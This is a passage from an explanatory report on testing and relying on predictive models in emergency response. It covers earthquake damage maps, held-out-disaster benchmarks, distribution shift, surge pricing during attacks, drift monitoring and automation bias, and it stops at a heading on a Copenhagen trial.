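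Wani replied that One Concern never told responders to give up their own judgement and had repeatedly asked cities for better building data. He did not think errors in the product would cause more deaths. Company leaders said frequent revisions were normal in Silicon Valley and helped customers. The request for better data was reasonable, since a model can't assess a building that is missing from its records. His point about judgement is weaker, because San Francisco had planned to act on the map before anyone inspected the damage. Tom Logan, a former intern, warned that a wrong map could draw attention away from people who needed help. He said the company withdrew a job offer after he raised concerns.

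One Concern later moved further into insurance. The Japanese insurer Sompo invested $15 million after a pilot project in Kumamoto, according to Coverager's *One Concern partners with Sompo for resilience solutions in Japan*. In June 2021 One Concern announced another $45 million from Sompo and valued the partnership at more than $100 million. FF News reported that it then supplied the broker WTW with scores for how vulnerable a business is to losing power or transport. One Concern now describes its work as helping organisations manage business disruption and downtime. An insurer has time to check a city block's result if it looks wrong, but a rescue crew usually does not.

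### How accuracy can mislead

Suppose an earthquake damages 1,000 of a city's 10,000 buildings. A model that labels every building undamaged is 90% accurate, because 9,000 of its labels are correct, but it directs no help to the damaged buildings.

A second model finds 800 of the damaged buildings and wrongly flags 900 sound ones. It makes 1,100 mistakes and is 89% accurate, so a buyer who compared only accuracy would choose the model that finds nothing. Recall, the share of damaged buildings a model finds, is 80% for the second model and zero for the first. The second model's precision, the share of flagged buildings that are damaged, is 47%, so a crew sent to a flagged building would find damage about half the time.

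Recall and precision still don't show where the mistakes are. Suppose the city has 20 districts of 500 buildings each and enough crews for four districts. Four hard-hit districts have 150 damaged buildings each, and the other 16 have 25 each. If the second model's errors are spread evenly, the hard-hit districts get the most flags, so crews go there and reach 600 damaged buildings.

Suppose a third model also finds 800 damaged buildings and wrongly flags 900. It finds 100 damaged buildings in each hard-hit district and every damaged building elsewhere, but its false alarms are all in four lightly damaged districts, perhaps because old records list their buildings as a weaker type. Those four districts get 250 flags each, while the hard-hit ones get only 100 each. Crews sent to the four districts with the most flags reach 100 damaged buildings, half as many as they would expect to reach by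 picking districts at random.

| | Finds no damage | Errors spread evenly | False alarms in four districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 89% | 89% |
| Recall | 0% | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | None flagged | 47% | 47% |
| Share of damaged buildings in the four districts chosen | 20% on average, by chance | 60% | 10% |

Something close to the case in the first column has happened in practice. *Improved MambdaBDA Framework for Robust Building Damage Assessment Across Disaster Domains* (2026) took models trained on other disasters and tested them on images from an earthquake in Turkey. The baseline model's F1-score was 97 out of 100 for undamaged buildings, but 0, 2.5 and 18 for the three grades of damage.

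Averages also hide how often models miss damaged buildings that stand among intact ones. The nine models examined in *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026) missed between a third and a half of such buildings, though they were nearly perfect on buildings in the same state as their neighbours. A manager ranking districts might never notice these misses, but a crew looking for one collapsed building on an otherwise intact street would. Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* that relying on a single overall score is unsound, and they propose comparing models on several scores.

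### Leaving out whole disasters

The closest substitute for testing a model on a future disaster is testing it on a past one left out of its training data. Researchers train the model on all the other disasters, then test it on that one. If they pick test images at random instead, images of the same hurricane can end up in both the training and test sets, and the model can do well by recognising that hurricane. Picking random hours for an ambulance backtest creates a similar problem.

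In *Shortcut Learning in Geospatial Foundation Model Embeddings for Cross-Disaster Damage Assessment*, Shibli, Nascetti and Ban (2026) used four large pretrained image models to predict whether a satellite image contained at least one damaged building. The images came from two collections covering past disasters, xView2 and BRIGHT. They scored the predictions by balanced accuracy, which is the average of two shares: the share of images with damage that were classified correctly, and the same share for images without damage. A model that always predicts no damage scores 0.5, as does random guessing on average.

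Dietrich, Alfredsson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison in *The Potential of Copernicus Satellites for Disaster Response*, using free satellite images that show much less detail. They scored models on both locating buildings and detecting damage. *Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 BRIGHT Challenge, a public competition with a harder task. Entrants had to outline every building and grade its damage by comparing a photograph from before the disaster with a radar image from after it. The final round used a wildfire in California and a hurricane in Jamaica, neither of which was in the training data.

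| Test | Score on familiar disasters | Score on new disasters |
|---|---|---|
| Shibli and colleagues, xView2 | 0.807 | 0.638 |
| Shibli and colleagues, BRIGHT | 0.818 | 0.568 |
| Dietrich and colleagues, best model on familiar disasters | 0.800 | 0.655 |
| Dietrich and colleagues, best model on new disasters | 0.761 | 0.710 |
| BRIGHT Challenge, leader on familiar disasters | 0.513 | 0.069 |
| BRIGHT Challenge, winner on new disasters | Not given | 0.182 |

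The three studies used different measures, so scores are comparable only within a row or a study. Every model with both scores did worse on new disasters. The drops varied enough that, in both the Dietrich study and the BRIGHT Challenge, a city that chose the model that scored best on familiar disasters would not have picked the best one for new disasters. Among teams that competed in both rounds of the challenge, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.35.

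The challenge's measure penalises imprecise outlines, which hardly matter to a manager choosing between districts, so the low scores don't mean that the winner's map was 82% wrong. However, the organisers released unlabelled images of the new disasters a week before the deadline, and the winning team adapted its model to them during that week, which is longer than a search crew can wait for a map.

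Shibli and colleagues also tried predicting damage without images. When they chose test images at random, a program given only the type of disaster and a few technical details, such as the sensor, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.725 on xView2. On new disasters it fell to 0.498, no better than guessing. A program given only the number of buildings in each image did much better on new disasters, scoring 0.629 on xView2, almost as high as the image models, and 0.653 on BRIGHT, where it beat them. An image with more buildings is more likely to contain a damaged one, so part of this success comes from how the researchers defined the task. They also converted BRIGHT's radar images to the format of colour photographs instead of processing them as radar, which probably held the image models back, but a vendor's model still ought to beat a count of buildings.

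Even testing on held-out disasters gives few independent results. Dietrich and colleagues' best model on new disasters scored 0.799 overall for damage detection across five held-out disasters. It scored 0.833 for a wildfire in Santa Rosa, 0.830 for a volcanic eruption in Guatemala, 0.690 for flooding in Nepal, 0.385 for Hurricane Matthew and 0.249 for a tsunami in Indonesia. The average is about 0.60 if each disaster counts equally. Treating the five as a random sample of future disasters gives a 95% range for that average of roughly 0.27 to 0.93. None of the five was an earthquake, so a city on a fault can learn very little about its own risk from these figures.

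### What a city can check in advance

A map of estimated shaking makes a good benchmark because USGS provides one free. In the example with 20 districts, crews following the better model reached 600 damaged buildings. If ranking districts by shaking and number of buildings would have led them to 550, the model adds 50. If the simple ranking also led them to 600, the model did not improve the choice of districts, and the city would be paying only for a better display. That display might still help an overworked emergency manager, and Wani argued that bringing scattered data together was part of what One Concern offered.

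Planners can also check a model's components separately. One Concern sent its building records to another company, Haselton Baker Risk Group, which calculated the damage with a free government method. A city could have quickly found the missing Costco by comparing the building records with its own property register. It could also test the shaking estimates on moderate earthquakes, which are far more common than destructive ones, and compare the fragility curves with damage surveys from elsewhere.

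This approach can also show which component has failed. For an earthquake in Mexico, Dietrich and colleagues' model located buildings well but scored zero for detecting damage, although it had trained on other images of the same earthquake. The damage was scattered among small buildings and too fine for even a person to see in the satellite images, so better building records would not have helped.

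A forecast should also come with a range. In the earlier example of a block with brick and timber buildings, the forecast was about 55 severely damaged buildings if the ground shook at 0.45 g. If the shaking could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6 g, the range is 27 to 85. A manager who sees only "55" when assigning crews might not realise that the difference between this block and a neighbouring one with a forecast of 50 means almost nothing.

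Wani said that uncertainty was hard to convey to officials who lacked technical backgrounds and wanted clear answers. That difficulty justifies designing the map carefully, but it is a poor reason to leave out the range. Ranges are also hard to test. If a vendor's ranges contain the true number 90% of the time, the chance that they will do so in all five of five disasters is 59%. Ranges that are right only 70% of the time would still have a 17% chance of being right in all five.

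Exercises test parts of the system that a backtest leaves out, such as whether the software runs on responders' equipment and whether they understand the result. In the CURSE'26 drone exercise, damage-assessment software worked well on all eight missions that captured buildings, according to *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* (2026). Operators never had to realign the building outlines by hand, which could save time in a real response. But most of the buildings were undamaged, and the researchers had to use a version of the F1-score that counts every building equally, which is the same as accuracy when each building gets one label. The exercise therefore gave good evidence about the workflow but little evidence about whether the software would find damage.

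McDonald knew Seattle well enough to spot results that made no sense in the city's simulated earthquake. Running the same scenario on each new version of the software also showed how unstable the predictions were, even though no one knew the right answer.

### Buying a model that the vendor keeps secret

One Concern did not publish its results in peer-reviewed journals. Its communications director, Ben Colombo, said the company was protecting its methods from competitors, and agreed that customers simply had to trust it. Its chief technology officer, Nicole Hu, said the company was very transparent about accuracy and that cities loved this. McDonald said Seattle would be more comfortable with an independent review.

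A company that has spent years on a method can reasonably keep it secret from rivals and still let someone else test it. In the BRIGHT Challenge, teams uploaded their predictions, and a server scored them against damage labels the teams had never seen. The organisers required code only from the top finishers, and they limited each team to ten submissions in the final round, which made it harder to improve a score by trial and error. A group of cities could test vendors' models the same way and share the cost.

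The most useful evidence would be a table with one row for each disaster the vendor left out of training. Each row should give the share of damaged buildings in the districts the model ranked first, next to the share in the districts that would have ranked first on a shaking map. Both shares should cover only as many districts as the city's crews can search, because a model that ranks 20 districts well may still get the first four wrong. A vendor with only two or three such disasters should say so rather than pool the buildings from all of them into one percentage.

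The buyer also needs a list of every area the model can't analyse, and a map that marks those areas differently from undamaged ones. Seattle's experience suggests that the contract should require the vendor to rerun a fixed set of scenarios before each update, and should let the city keep the old version until somebody has explained the differences in the results. Otherwise an update can force staff to revise plans they have nearly finished.

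The US Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, requires federal agencies to test an AI system before using it as a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect safety. An agency that can't see the code or data must test the system another way, for example by giving the vendor test cases and examining the results. The memorandum doesn't specify whole-disaster tests or comparisons with a shaking map, and it doesn't bind city governments.

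Cities may also ask fewer questions about a product when someone else pays for it. When Seattle balked at One Concern's price, the insurer American Family paid $250,000 for the city to use the product and received access to predictions in return. Seattle's emergency management director, Barb Graff, said the city would keep using the service despite being frustrated with it, especially since it cost the city nothing.

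## When conditions differ from the training data

Backtests, simulations and field trials all measure how well a model works under conditions that have already occurred. A pandemic, hurricane or attack can change those conditions in weeks or minutes. Forecasts can then be badly wrong even though the software has not changed and its past scores were excellent.

### How conditions shift

*X* stands for a model's inputs, such as the temperature, the hour or an aerial photograph, and *Y* for the need it predicts. P(*X*) describes how often each input appears in the training data. P(*Y* | *X*) is the probability of each level of need given the inputs. P′(*X*) and P′(*Y* | *X*) are the same quantities after conditions change.

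In covariate shift, only the inputs change:

P′(*X*) ≠ P(*X*), but P′(*Y* | *X*) = P(*Y* | *X*)

Suppose a city that rarely freezes has a week of ice. Ice makes crashes more likely there, as it always has, but the training data contain only two icy days, so that week's ambulance forecast is mostly guesswork. A ride-hailing company might face the same problem with a concert for 80,000 people in a city whose biggest past event drew 20,000.

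In concept shift, the same inputs go with a different level of need:

P′(*Y* | *X*) ≠ P(*Y* | *X*)

During a pandemic, there may be fewer ambulance calls on a mild Tuesday than there used to be, because people stay at home and avoid hospitals. When offices let staff work from home, there are fewer ride requests at 8 a.m. on Monday than there were a year earlier. This kind of change, called concept shift, is harder to notice than covariate shift because the temperature, day and hour all look normal.

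In a feedback loop, a system's advice changes the data that engineers later use to train or judge it:

data in period *t* + 1 = *F*(conditions in period *t* + 1, advice in period *t*)

Suppose an earthquake damages 100 buildings in each of two districts. Early reports list 11 damaged buildings in the first district and 10 in the second. Each day the city sends its only inspection team to the district with the longer list, and the team finds five more. After ten days the lists show 61 and 10, so a model trained on them would rate the first district as about six times as badly hit. Alternating between the districts would have produced lists of 36 and 35. But if one district really had been much worse, alternating would have wasted half the inspections.

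Feedback loops in ride-hailing can also make waiting times swing back and forth. Suppose 15 drivers are queuing at an airport that gets one request a minute, and the app correctly forecasts a 15-minute wait. If twenty more drivers see the forecast and join the queue, the last of them waits 35 minutes. If the next day's forecast is 35 minutes, few drivers come and the wait is short again. An engineer who looked only at the errors would blame the model for a forecast that was accurate when drivers read it.

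Acting on good advice can also make later training data misleading. If a flood forecast leads a city to evacuate a district, few people will call for help from there. A model trained on those calls would associate deep water with little need. Engineers can avoid this only if they record how people responded to the forecast as well as what happened afterwards.

### When a nearly perfect placement fails

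A disaster can overwhelm a service even if it barely changes where the vehicles should be. In the running two-district example, the planner expects 10 calls in A and 5 in B, and puts two ambulances in A and one in B. Suppose a disaster raises B's calls to 12 and the busy probability from 0.4 to 0.8. The planned placement then covers

10(1 − 0.8²) + 12(1 − 0.8) = 3.6 + 2.4 = 6 calls

out of 22, or 27%. The best placement, with one ambulance in A and two in B, covers 2 + 4.32 = 6.32.

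| Conditions | Planned placement covers | Best placement covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day: 15 calls, busy probability 0.4 | 11.4 (76%) | 11.4 (76%) |
| Extra calls only: 22 calls, busy probability 0.4 | 15.6 (71%) | 16.08 (73%) |
| Disaster: 22 calls, busy probability 0.8 | 6 (27%) | 6.32 (29%) |

The decision loss is 0.32 calls, while the rise in the busy probability causes a loss of 9.6 calls, 30 times as much. Extra calls alone would raise the busy probability only to about 0.59. It would reach 0.8 only if each call also occupied an ambulance for about 36% longer, which is plausible when roads are blocked and hospitals are full.

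Queues grow faster than the busy probability. When that probability doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, the percentage of callers who find every ambulance busy rises from 14% to 65%. These figures come from Erlang C, a standard queueing formula, and assume that calls arrive at random and the three ambulances share them.

Adding vehicles would help far more than improving the map. If neighbouring services lend three ambulances, each vehicle is busy only 40% of the time with the same workload. With three ambulances in each district, coverage rises from 27% to 94%. A forecast of the surge is still valuable if it comes early enough to request those extra ambulances, even if it would hardly change where the city's own ambulances wait.

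### Forecasts during COVID-19

The pandemic gave researchers a rare chance to measure a large shift in conditions, because ambulance services and hospitals kept counting patients throughout. Rashed, Kodera and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge discovery from emergency ambulance dispatch during COVID-19*, forecast daily ambulance dispatches in Nagoya, a Japanese city of 2.3 million, using a neural network whose inputs were temperature, humidity and whether it was a working day. Napoli, Smith-Shain and colleagues (2023), in *The Accuracy of Predictive Analytics in Forecasting Emergency Department Volume*, studied monthly visits to four emergency departments, using methods that project recent levels, trends and seasonal patterns forward.

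| Average forecast error | Before COVID-19 | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagoya dispatches, all patients | 7.1% | 19.1% | Not studied |
| Nagoya dispatches, children | 23.2% | 69.8% | Not studied |
| Four emergency departments | 3.88% | 15.21% | 6.45% |
| The children's department among them | 6.42% | 25.18% | 12.34% |

In Nagoya, the network forecast an average of 371 dispatches a day for January to August 2020, but the actual average was 316. People called less at any given temperature, and the weather was no more unusual than before, so this is a clear case of concept shift. A service that followed the forecast would have had too many ambulances ready, which is safer than having too few. Calls did not fall everywhere, however. *Predicting Covid-19 EMS Incidents from Daily Hospitalization Trends* (2021) notes that use of emergency medical services varied around the world early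 in the pandemic.

Rashed and colleagues then added data on how many mobile phones were near Nagoya's main station, and the error fell to 4.7%, lower than in a normal year. That figure is probably too low. The phone data began in April 2020, and the researchers filled in earlier months by assumption and interpolation. The network could therefore have learned how an empty station related to ambulance calls only from 2020, the year they used to test it. The idea still seems sound, because phone data can show changes in behaviour that weather data can't.

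The hospital study shows how a forecasting method's past accuracy can mislead a buyer. In the three adult departments, one of Excel's built-in methods had the lowest average error before the pandemic, at 2.18%, and the highest during it, at 16.69%. A simpler method that ignored the seasons had the highest error before the pandemic, at 5.01%, but a lower error than the Excel method during it, at 12.99%. Napoli and colleagues also found that accuracy improved only about two years after the first shock, and even then had not returned to its earlier level.

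Short-term ride forecasts should recover faster because they rely on recent requests. In the toy ride model from earlier, 70% of the forecast comes from current requests and the rest from the same hour last week. If requests everywhere drop from 40 to 20, the forecast is 14 + 12 = 26, or 30% too high. A week later, last week's figure is also 20 and the error disappears. A model that depends on a year of history would take much longer to recover, and if a model's only inputs were the weather and the calendar, its forecasts would stay too high until it was retrained.

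### Damage models at the 2024 hurricanes

Tests that hold out whole disasters from training have shown how much accuracy an image model can lose on a new one, but records from real responses are rarer. Manzini, Perali and Murphy (2025) describe a model that grades building damage in drone images in *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response*. Florida's response teams used the model after Hurricane Debby in August 2024 and Hurricane Helene that September.

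The researchers trained eight model designs on 17,624 labelled buildings from six disasters and tested them on 4,092 buildings from four others: two hurricanes, a wildfire and a tornado outbreak. They scored each design by macro F1, which averages the F1-scores for five damage grades so that rare grades count as much as common ones. The best design scored 0.554, compared with 0.175 for random labels. Two designs built on a large image network did no better than random. Some of what the best design learned therefore applied to new disasters, but a crew could not have relied on its grade for any single building.

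After the two hurricanes, the model graded 415 buildings in about 18 minutes. A companion paper (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2025, in *Challenges and Research Directions*) describes how field conditions changed the model's inputs, and states that the team did not study the accuracy of the grades.

The clearest case was Dekle Beach, a coastal community hit by Helene. Wireless connections were poor, so the drone crew shrank the images before sending them. Each pixel then covered about 25 cm of ground, compared with less than 2 cm in the sharpest images from the same storm. The researchers judged the model's output invalid and withheld it. When they later ran the model on the full-size images, 82.6% of the buildings got a different grade. Separately, correcting building outlines that did not line up with the images changed 39.1% of the grades.

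These percentages probably come from only the 46 buildings at Dekle Beach whose outlines the team corrected, since 38 and 18 out of 46 give 82.6% and 39.1%. A changed grade is not necessarily wrong, and nobody had checked the grades against the buildings themselves, although *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments* later describes the 39.1% as a loss of performance. The result does show that two versions of one photograph can produce almost unrelated damage maps.

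Researchers kept a bad map from reaching emergency managers by inspecting every output first. Manzini and colleagues call this unsustainable because researchers may not be available at the next disaster. Speed mattered less because the images typically took about a day to reach the model.

The team used a similar model to assess road damage from the same hurricanes. According to *A Benchmark Dataset for Spatially Aligned Road Damage Assessment* (2025), practitioners immediately inspected damage that the model reported but largely ignored roads it labelled clear. They found false alarms much easier to tolerate than missed damage. This approach suits a model whose mistakes are mostly false alarms, but if the model mostly misses damage in an unfamiliar disaster, nobody may find the errors.

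The researchers have since trained 91 practitioners from 57 agencies to use the building model. Of the 21 who answered a survey, nine expected to use it in the 2025 hurricane season and 11 said maybe. The practitioners asked only one question about how the researchers had evaluated the model. They mostly wanted output that fitted their existing tools.

Microsoft's HASTE learns from images of the new disaster, which reduces the difference between its training data and the conditions it faces, including unfamiliar buildings and lighting. It can't correct errors in the operator's labels, and Manzini and colleagues note that damage grades from aerial images are inconsistent with those from inspectors on the ground.

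### When a crowd flees an attack

When a crowd runs from an attack, many people request rides from a small area with few free cars, as they do when a concert ends. Sending drivers to the area makes sense after a concert but could lead them towards a gunman after an attack, and the number of requests doesn't distinguish the two.

In December 2014, a gunman took hostages in a café in central Sydney. The authorities ordered the public away from the scene, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Uber jacked up prices during Sydney hostage crisis*. Requests rose as people left, and Uber's software raised fares, reportedly to four times the normal price (CNN Money, 2014). An Uber spokesperson said that surge pricing remained in place to bring more drivers online to pick up people from the area.

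Uber reversed course the same day, made rides out of the centre free, and refunded the higher fares. Curran (2014) wrote in the company's statement, *An Apology*, that surge pricing had started automatically and that not stopping it immediately was the wrong decision. But the software was not the only cause, because staff had seen its response and endorsed it. Christensen, in *Uber apologises over Sydney Siege price surge*, points out that Uber's social media posts had promoted the higher rates as a way of getting drivers into the centre.

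The apology doesn't include how many drivers came or how close they got to the café, so we can't tell from it whether the higher fares put anyone in danger. A driver collecting office workers elsewhere in central Sydney, several streets from the café, may have been quite safe and very useful. But the advice could still go wrong, because a driver in the suburbs who sees a high fare may not know there is a gunman, and so be unable to weigh the extra money against the risk.

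Uber promised a standard global policy for disasters and emergencies. Later cases suggest it now responds faster, but still after fares have risen. During the London Bridge attack in June 2017, a rider reported fares at 2.1 times the normal level, and Uber said it suspended surge pricing once it heard about the attack, according to Fortune (2017). Police killed the attackers within eight minutes of the first call, so a company that waits for a person to confirm the news may act only after the most dangerous period is over.

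Fares also rose after a shooting at a Brooklyn subway station in April 2022. BNN Bloomberg's *Uber Disables Surge Pricing Near Brooklyn Subway Shooting* (2022) reports that Uber then turned off surge pricing nearby and capped fares across the city. Uber already had a 24-hour security centre and a policy of immediately capping fares in the affected area during major emergencies. Lyft also turned off surge pricing in the area, according to *Uber and Lyft halt surge pricing after New York City shooting* (Davalos, 2022).

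These measures depend on someone telling the company what has happened. During a failure of Sydney's rail network, Uber capped fares late. Uber said the state transport agency had not told it about the shutdown until well after it began (2GB, *Uber shifts blame onto Sydney Trains after price surge outrage*). A formal agreement between Uber and the state addresses that weakness. According to Uber, the agreement gives its regional security team real-time updates and a named contact at the state's Transport Management Centre. The NSW Government's *The Minns Labor Government and Uber reach Australian first agreement* reports that the agreement was first used during a fire beside Sydney's Central Station, when Uber monitored and limited surge pricing.

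Capping fares mainly protects riders from high prices. It also weakens drivers' incentive to enter the area, but the area may still appear on a map of forecast earnings. A platform could protect drivers more directly by blocking all guidance into a police cordon, moving pickup points outside it, and telling drivers why. Drivers would still come close enough to help people leave.

Kyiv's experience during air-raid alerts supports keeping higher fares. During long alerts, citywide demand on the ride-hailing service Bolt rises by an average of 30–50%, while the number of active drivers falls. Interfax-Ukraine's *Uklon and Bolt see rising taxi demand in Kyiv* (2026) adds that the rival service Uklon can complete fewer rides at the height of an alert, despite the extra demand. A model trained on completed rides would wrongly link alerts with low demand, because its data would leave out unmet requests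 (censored demand).

Finance.ua's *Тарифи на таксі під час тривог можуть обмежити* reports Uklon's argument that if the government capped fares, drivers would refuse rides and the market would virtually stop during alerts. Bolt, Uklon, Uber and a fourth service nevertheless agreed to limit fares to 75% above the base fare. Afterwards, the companies told Interfax-Ukraine that some requests still went unfilled, and Uklon said that fares did not compensate some drivers for the risk. These statements are weak evidence against the cap because requests already exceeded the number of drivers before it, fuel costs had risen, and the companies benefit from higher fares.

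Drivers in Kyiv know when an alert is under way, so they can decide whether a higher fare is worth the risk. In Sydney, a driver could respond to the higher fare without knowing about the siege. Higher fares are much easier to defend if the platform explains the danger before drivers set off.

### Noticing that something has changed

A drift monitor is a regular check that compares a model's recent inputs or errors with those from its training period. Checking inputs gives the earliest warning. Software could have measured the resolution of the Dekle Beach images and stopped before grading any buildings. But an input check would have missed the change in Nagoya, because the weather and the calendar stayed normal.

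A service can detect concept shift only by checking its forecasts against outcomes, which arrive later. Nagoya's forecasts were off by about 26 dispatches a day in 2019, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. In 2020 they were too high by an average of 55 a day. A weekly average of the errors would probably have revealed a bias of that size within a week or two. A ride-hailing company can make the same check within the hour.

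Changes in the rate of rare events take much longer to detect. If a rural district goes from an average of one serious crash a week to two, a service that tolerates a 5% risk of a false alarm needs about ten weeks of data for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Errors in damage models are even harder to catch in time, because inspectors may need weeks to produce reliable grades, and by then the rescue is over. Monitoring call volume can also be misleading, because if the phones fail, the district with the most need may appear to have fewer calls than expected.

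Forecasters can detect that conditions have changed without knowing how to correct their forecasts. The hospitals in Napoli and colleagues' study would have known within months that their forecasts were poor, but the errors stayed high for about two years.

A prediction interval gives a range instead of a single number. Conformal prediction, a common method, builds this range from past errors. Suppose a service ranks the sizes of its forecast errors on 99 past days, and the 95th smallest is 60 calls. It forecasts tomorrow's calls as its best estimate plus or minus 60. If tomorrow resembles those days, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the interval has at least a 95% chance of containing the actual number of calls.

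The guarantee depends on that resemblance. A disaster produces errors unlike the 99 in the list, and the method does not ensure that they stay below 60. Even in an ordinary year, a 95% interval can miss on 18 days, and all 18 could be the storm days when accuracy matters most. In the two-district example, a Poisson forecast of 5 calls in B gives a 98% chance of between 1 and 10 calls, but the disaster brought 12. Under the model, 12 or more calls would occur on about one day in 180, but that figure does not measure how often disasters occur.

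Services can at least check whether their forecast intervals are reliable in normal times. In *Forecasting the daily demand for emergency medical ambulances in England and Wales*, Monks, Harper and colleagues (2023) judged forecasting methods partly by how often their 80% and 95% intervals contained actual demand over 84 days. Once an interval has passed that test, a run of days outside it is a useful warning that conditions may have changed.

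### Planning for more than one forecast

Robust placement prepares for several possible situations at once. In its strictest form, the planner chooses the placement with the best worst case:

max over *y* of min over *s* of *G*(*y*, *s*)

Here *y* is a placement, *s* is one of the situations the planner wants to prepare for, and *G* is the coverage. In the two-district example, the situations are the ordinary day and the disaster. The usual placement covers at least 6 calls in either situation, while placing one ambulance in A and two in B covers at least 6.32, so a strictly robust planner chooses the second placement.

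Placing ambulances for a disaster every day would be a poor decision. The city would cover 0.32 more calls on a disaster day but 1.2 fewer on every ordinary day (10.2 instead of 11.4), so it would break even only if disasters occurred on 79% of days. It would do better to keep the usual placement and move an ambulance when a disaster starts.

Robust methods make more sense when the uncertainty is about where the next few requests will come from, as it is every day in ride-hailing. Guo, Caros and Zhao, in *Robust Matching-Integrated Vehicle Rebalancing in Ride-Hailing System with Uncertain Demand*, give an example with one idle car and a request that is equally likely to come from any of four places. If the car drives to one of them, its distance to the request is 0, 3, 4 or 5 squares, an average of 3. If it waits somewhere between them, the distance is 1, 2, 2 or 3, an average of 2. The initial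 drive is the same length in both cases. By waiting in between, the car loses the chance of being exactly where the request appears but avoids being far from it.

In simulations with New York ride-hailing data, a method that plans repositioning and matching together shortened riders' waits in most scenarios compared with two existing methods. A version that also prepared for a range of demand did better when demand was uncertain. The advantage was greatest when there were plenty of cars. The two-district disaster suggests the same pattern, since few vehicles are left to position when nearly all are busy.

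Planners also have to choose the range of demand to prepare for. If it is too narrow, the plan offers little protection, and if it is too wide, cars sit idle. *Robust Vehicle Rebalancing with Deep Uncertainty in Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Systems* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a neural network to predict the range from past data. In tests with New York data, this method outperformed plans based on a single forecast. It roughly matched distributionally robust optimisation, which prepares for many possible probability distributions, and needed less computation. The tests assumed driverless cars that always follow instructions. Because the ranges come from past demand, they would be too narrow for an event unlike anything in the data.

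Stress tests cover events missing from the data. A planner invents a bad day, for example by doubling the calls, closing a bridge or shutting a station, and tests the usual plan against it. The table for the two-district disaster is a small stress test, and it showed that the city needed more ambulances rather than a better forecast. The planner doesn't need to predict when the bad day will come, but the test covers only what the planner thought to include. A planner who doubled the calls but left the busy probability at 0.4 would have concluded that the service could cope.

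Stress tests are particularly important for dispatch and placement programs trained by trial and error. Pettet and colleagues warn that such a program may be out of date by the time a city starts to use it, and may respond poorly to failures that its training left out. Training can't cover every possible assignment, since there are about 7 × 10²⁵ ways to place 20 ambulances among 30 waiting places. Programs that plan from the current situation don't need retraining, but someone still has to notice changes such as a closed bridge and enter them correctly.

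### A fallback plan and its trigger

A fallback plan sets out what staff should do when they can no longer trust the model. An ambulance service might ignore the model's suggested moves, return its vehicles to fixed stations, and ask neighbouring services for help. The plan will usually be worse than a working model's advice, but staff can practise it in advance and it doesn't depend on fresh data.

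Deciding when to activate the fallback plan is harder than designing the plan. Suppose the two-district service activates it when daily calls reach 22, the average expected in the disaster. Ordinary days average 15 calls, but random variation would still produce 22 or more on about 19 days a year. The service would also miss nearly half of disaster days, because calls often fall below their average. Raising the threshold to 25 would cut false alarms to about four a year, but the service would then miss 71% of disaster days. If the service waits for the day's total, the fallback will also start after much of the damage is done.

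A better trigger uses evidence from outside the model, such as strong shaking on a USGS map, a hospital closing or the loss of a mobile network. Any one of these could activate the plan without waiting for calls. False alarms would still occur, but asking neighbours to put three ambulances on standby for an hour is a much smaller problem than leaving 16 of 22 calls uncovered.

Kyiv's fare limit is a good example of a rule with a trigger that everyone can check, so no company has to decide during an attack whether the emergency is serious enough. UNN's *In Kyiv, the increase in taxi prices during alerts will be limited* (2026) reports that the limit applies during an air-raid alert or a stoppage of public transport. It stays in force for at least two hours after the all-clear for the most serious alerts, or until transport and bridge traffic return to normal, because many people travel home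 then. A trip that normally costs 200 hryvnias can cost no more than 350.

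## How dispatchers and drivers respond to a model's advice

The person using a model may notice its mistakes and prevent harm, but can also cause harm by ignoring correct advice. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes a standard definition that covers errors of commission and omission. A dispatcher makes a commission error by acting on a false alarm despite hearing the patient talking in the background. An emergency manager makes an omission error by skipping a district because the damage map shows nothing there, even though a nearby crew has reported collapsed houses. The opposite of automation bias is rejecting good advice without a good reason. *AI-induced deskilling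 in orthopedic surgery* traces the distinction between misuse and disuse of automation to a 1997 analysis by Parasuraman and Riley.

The outcome alone doesn't show whether a dispatcher or driver responded reasonably to a model's advice. A dispatcher who follows wrong advice with no evidence against it has been unlucky rather than biased, and a driver who rejects good advice may have had sensible reasons to doubt it.

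### Why a more accurate model may not help

For a yes-or-no decision, the chance that a person ends up with the right answer is

*ma* + (1 − *m*)*r*

where *m* is the chance that the advice is right, *a* is the share of right advice the person follows, and *r* is the share of wrong advice the person rejects. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time. Someone who always follows it is also right 90% of the time. Someone who follows it on four occasions out of five, chosen without regard to whether it is right, is correct only 74% of the time. A careful user who follows 99% of the right advice and rejects 60% of the wrong advice reaches 95%.

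If the vendor then improves the model to 95% accuracy, the careful user may trust it enough to stop checking. In that case he is still right 95% of the time, because the improvement has only replaced his checking.

Wrong advice can strongly affect trained people's judgments. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms and gave them suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

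Every group also gave a wrong rating to about a fifth of the mammograms that came with a correct suggestion. Because the same people rejected good advice and followed bad advice, telling them to trust the software either more or less would have reduced one kind of error and increased the other. The effect may differ in size for dispatchers, who work by phone and under more time pressure.

### The Copenhagen cardiac-arrest trial

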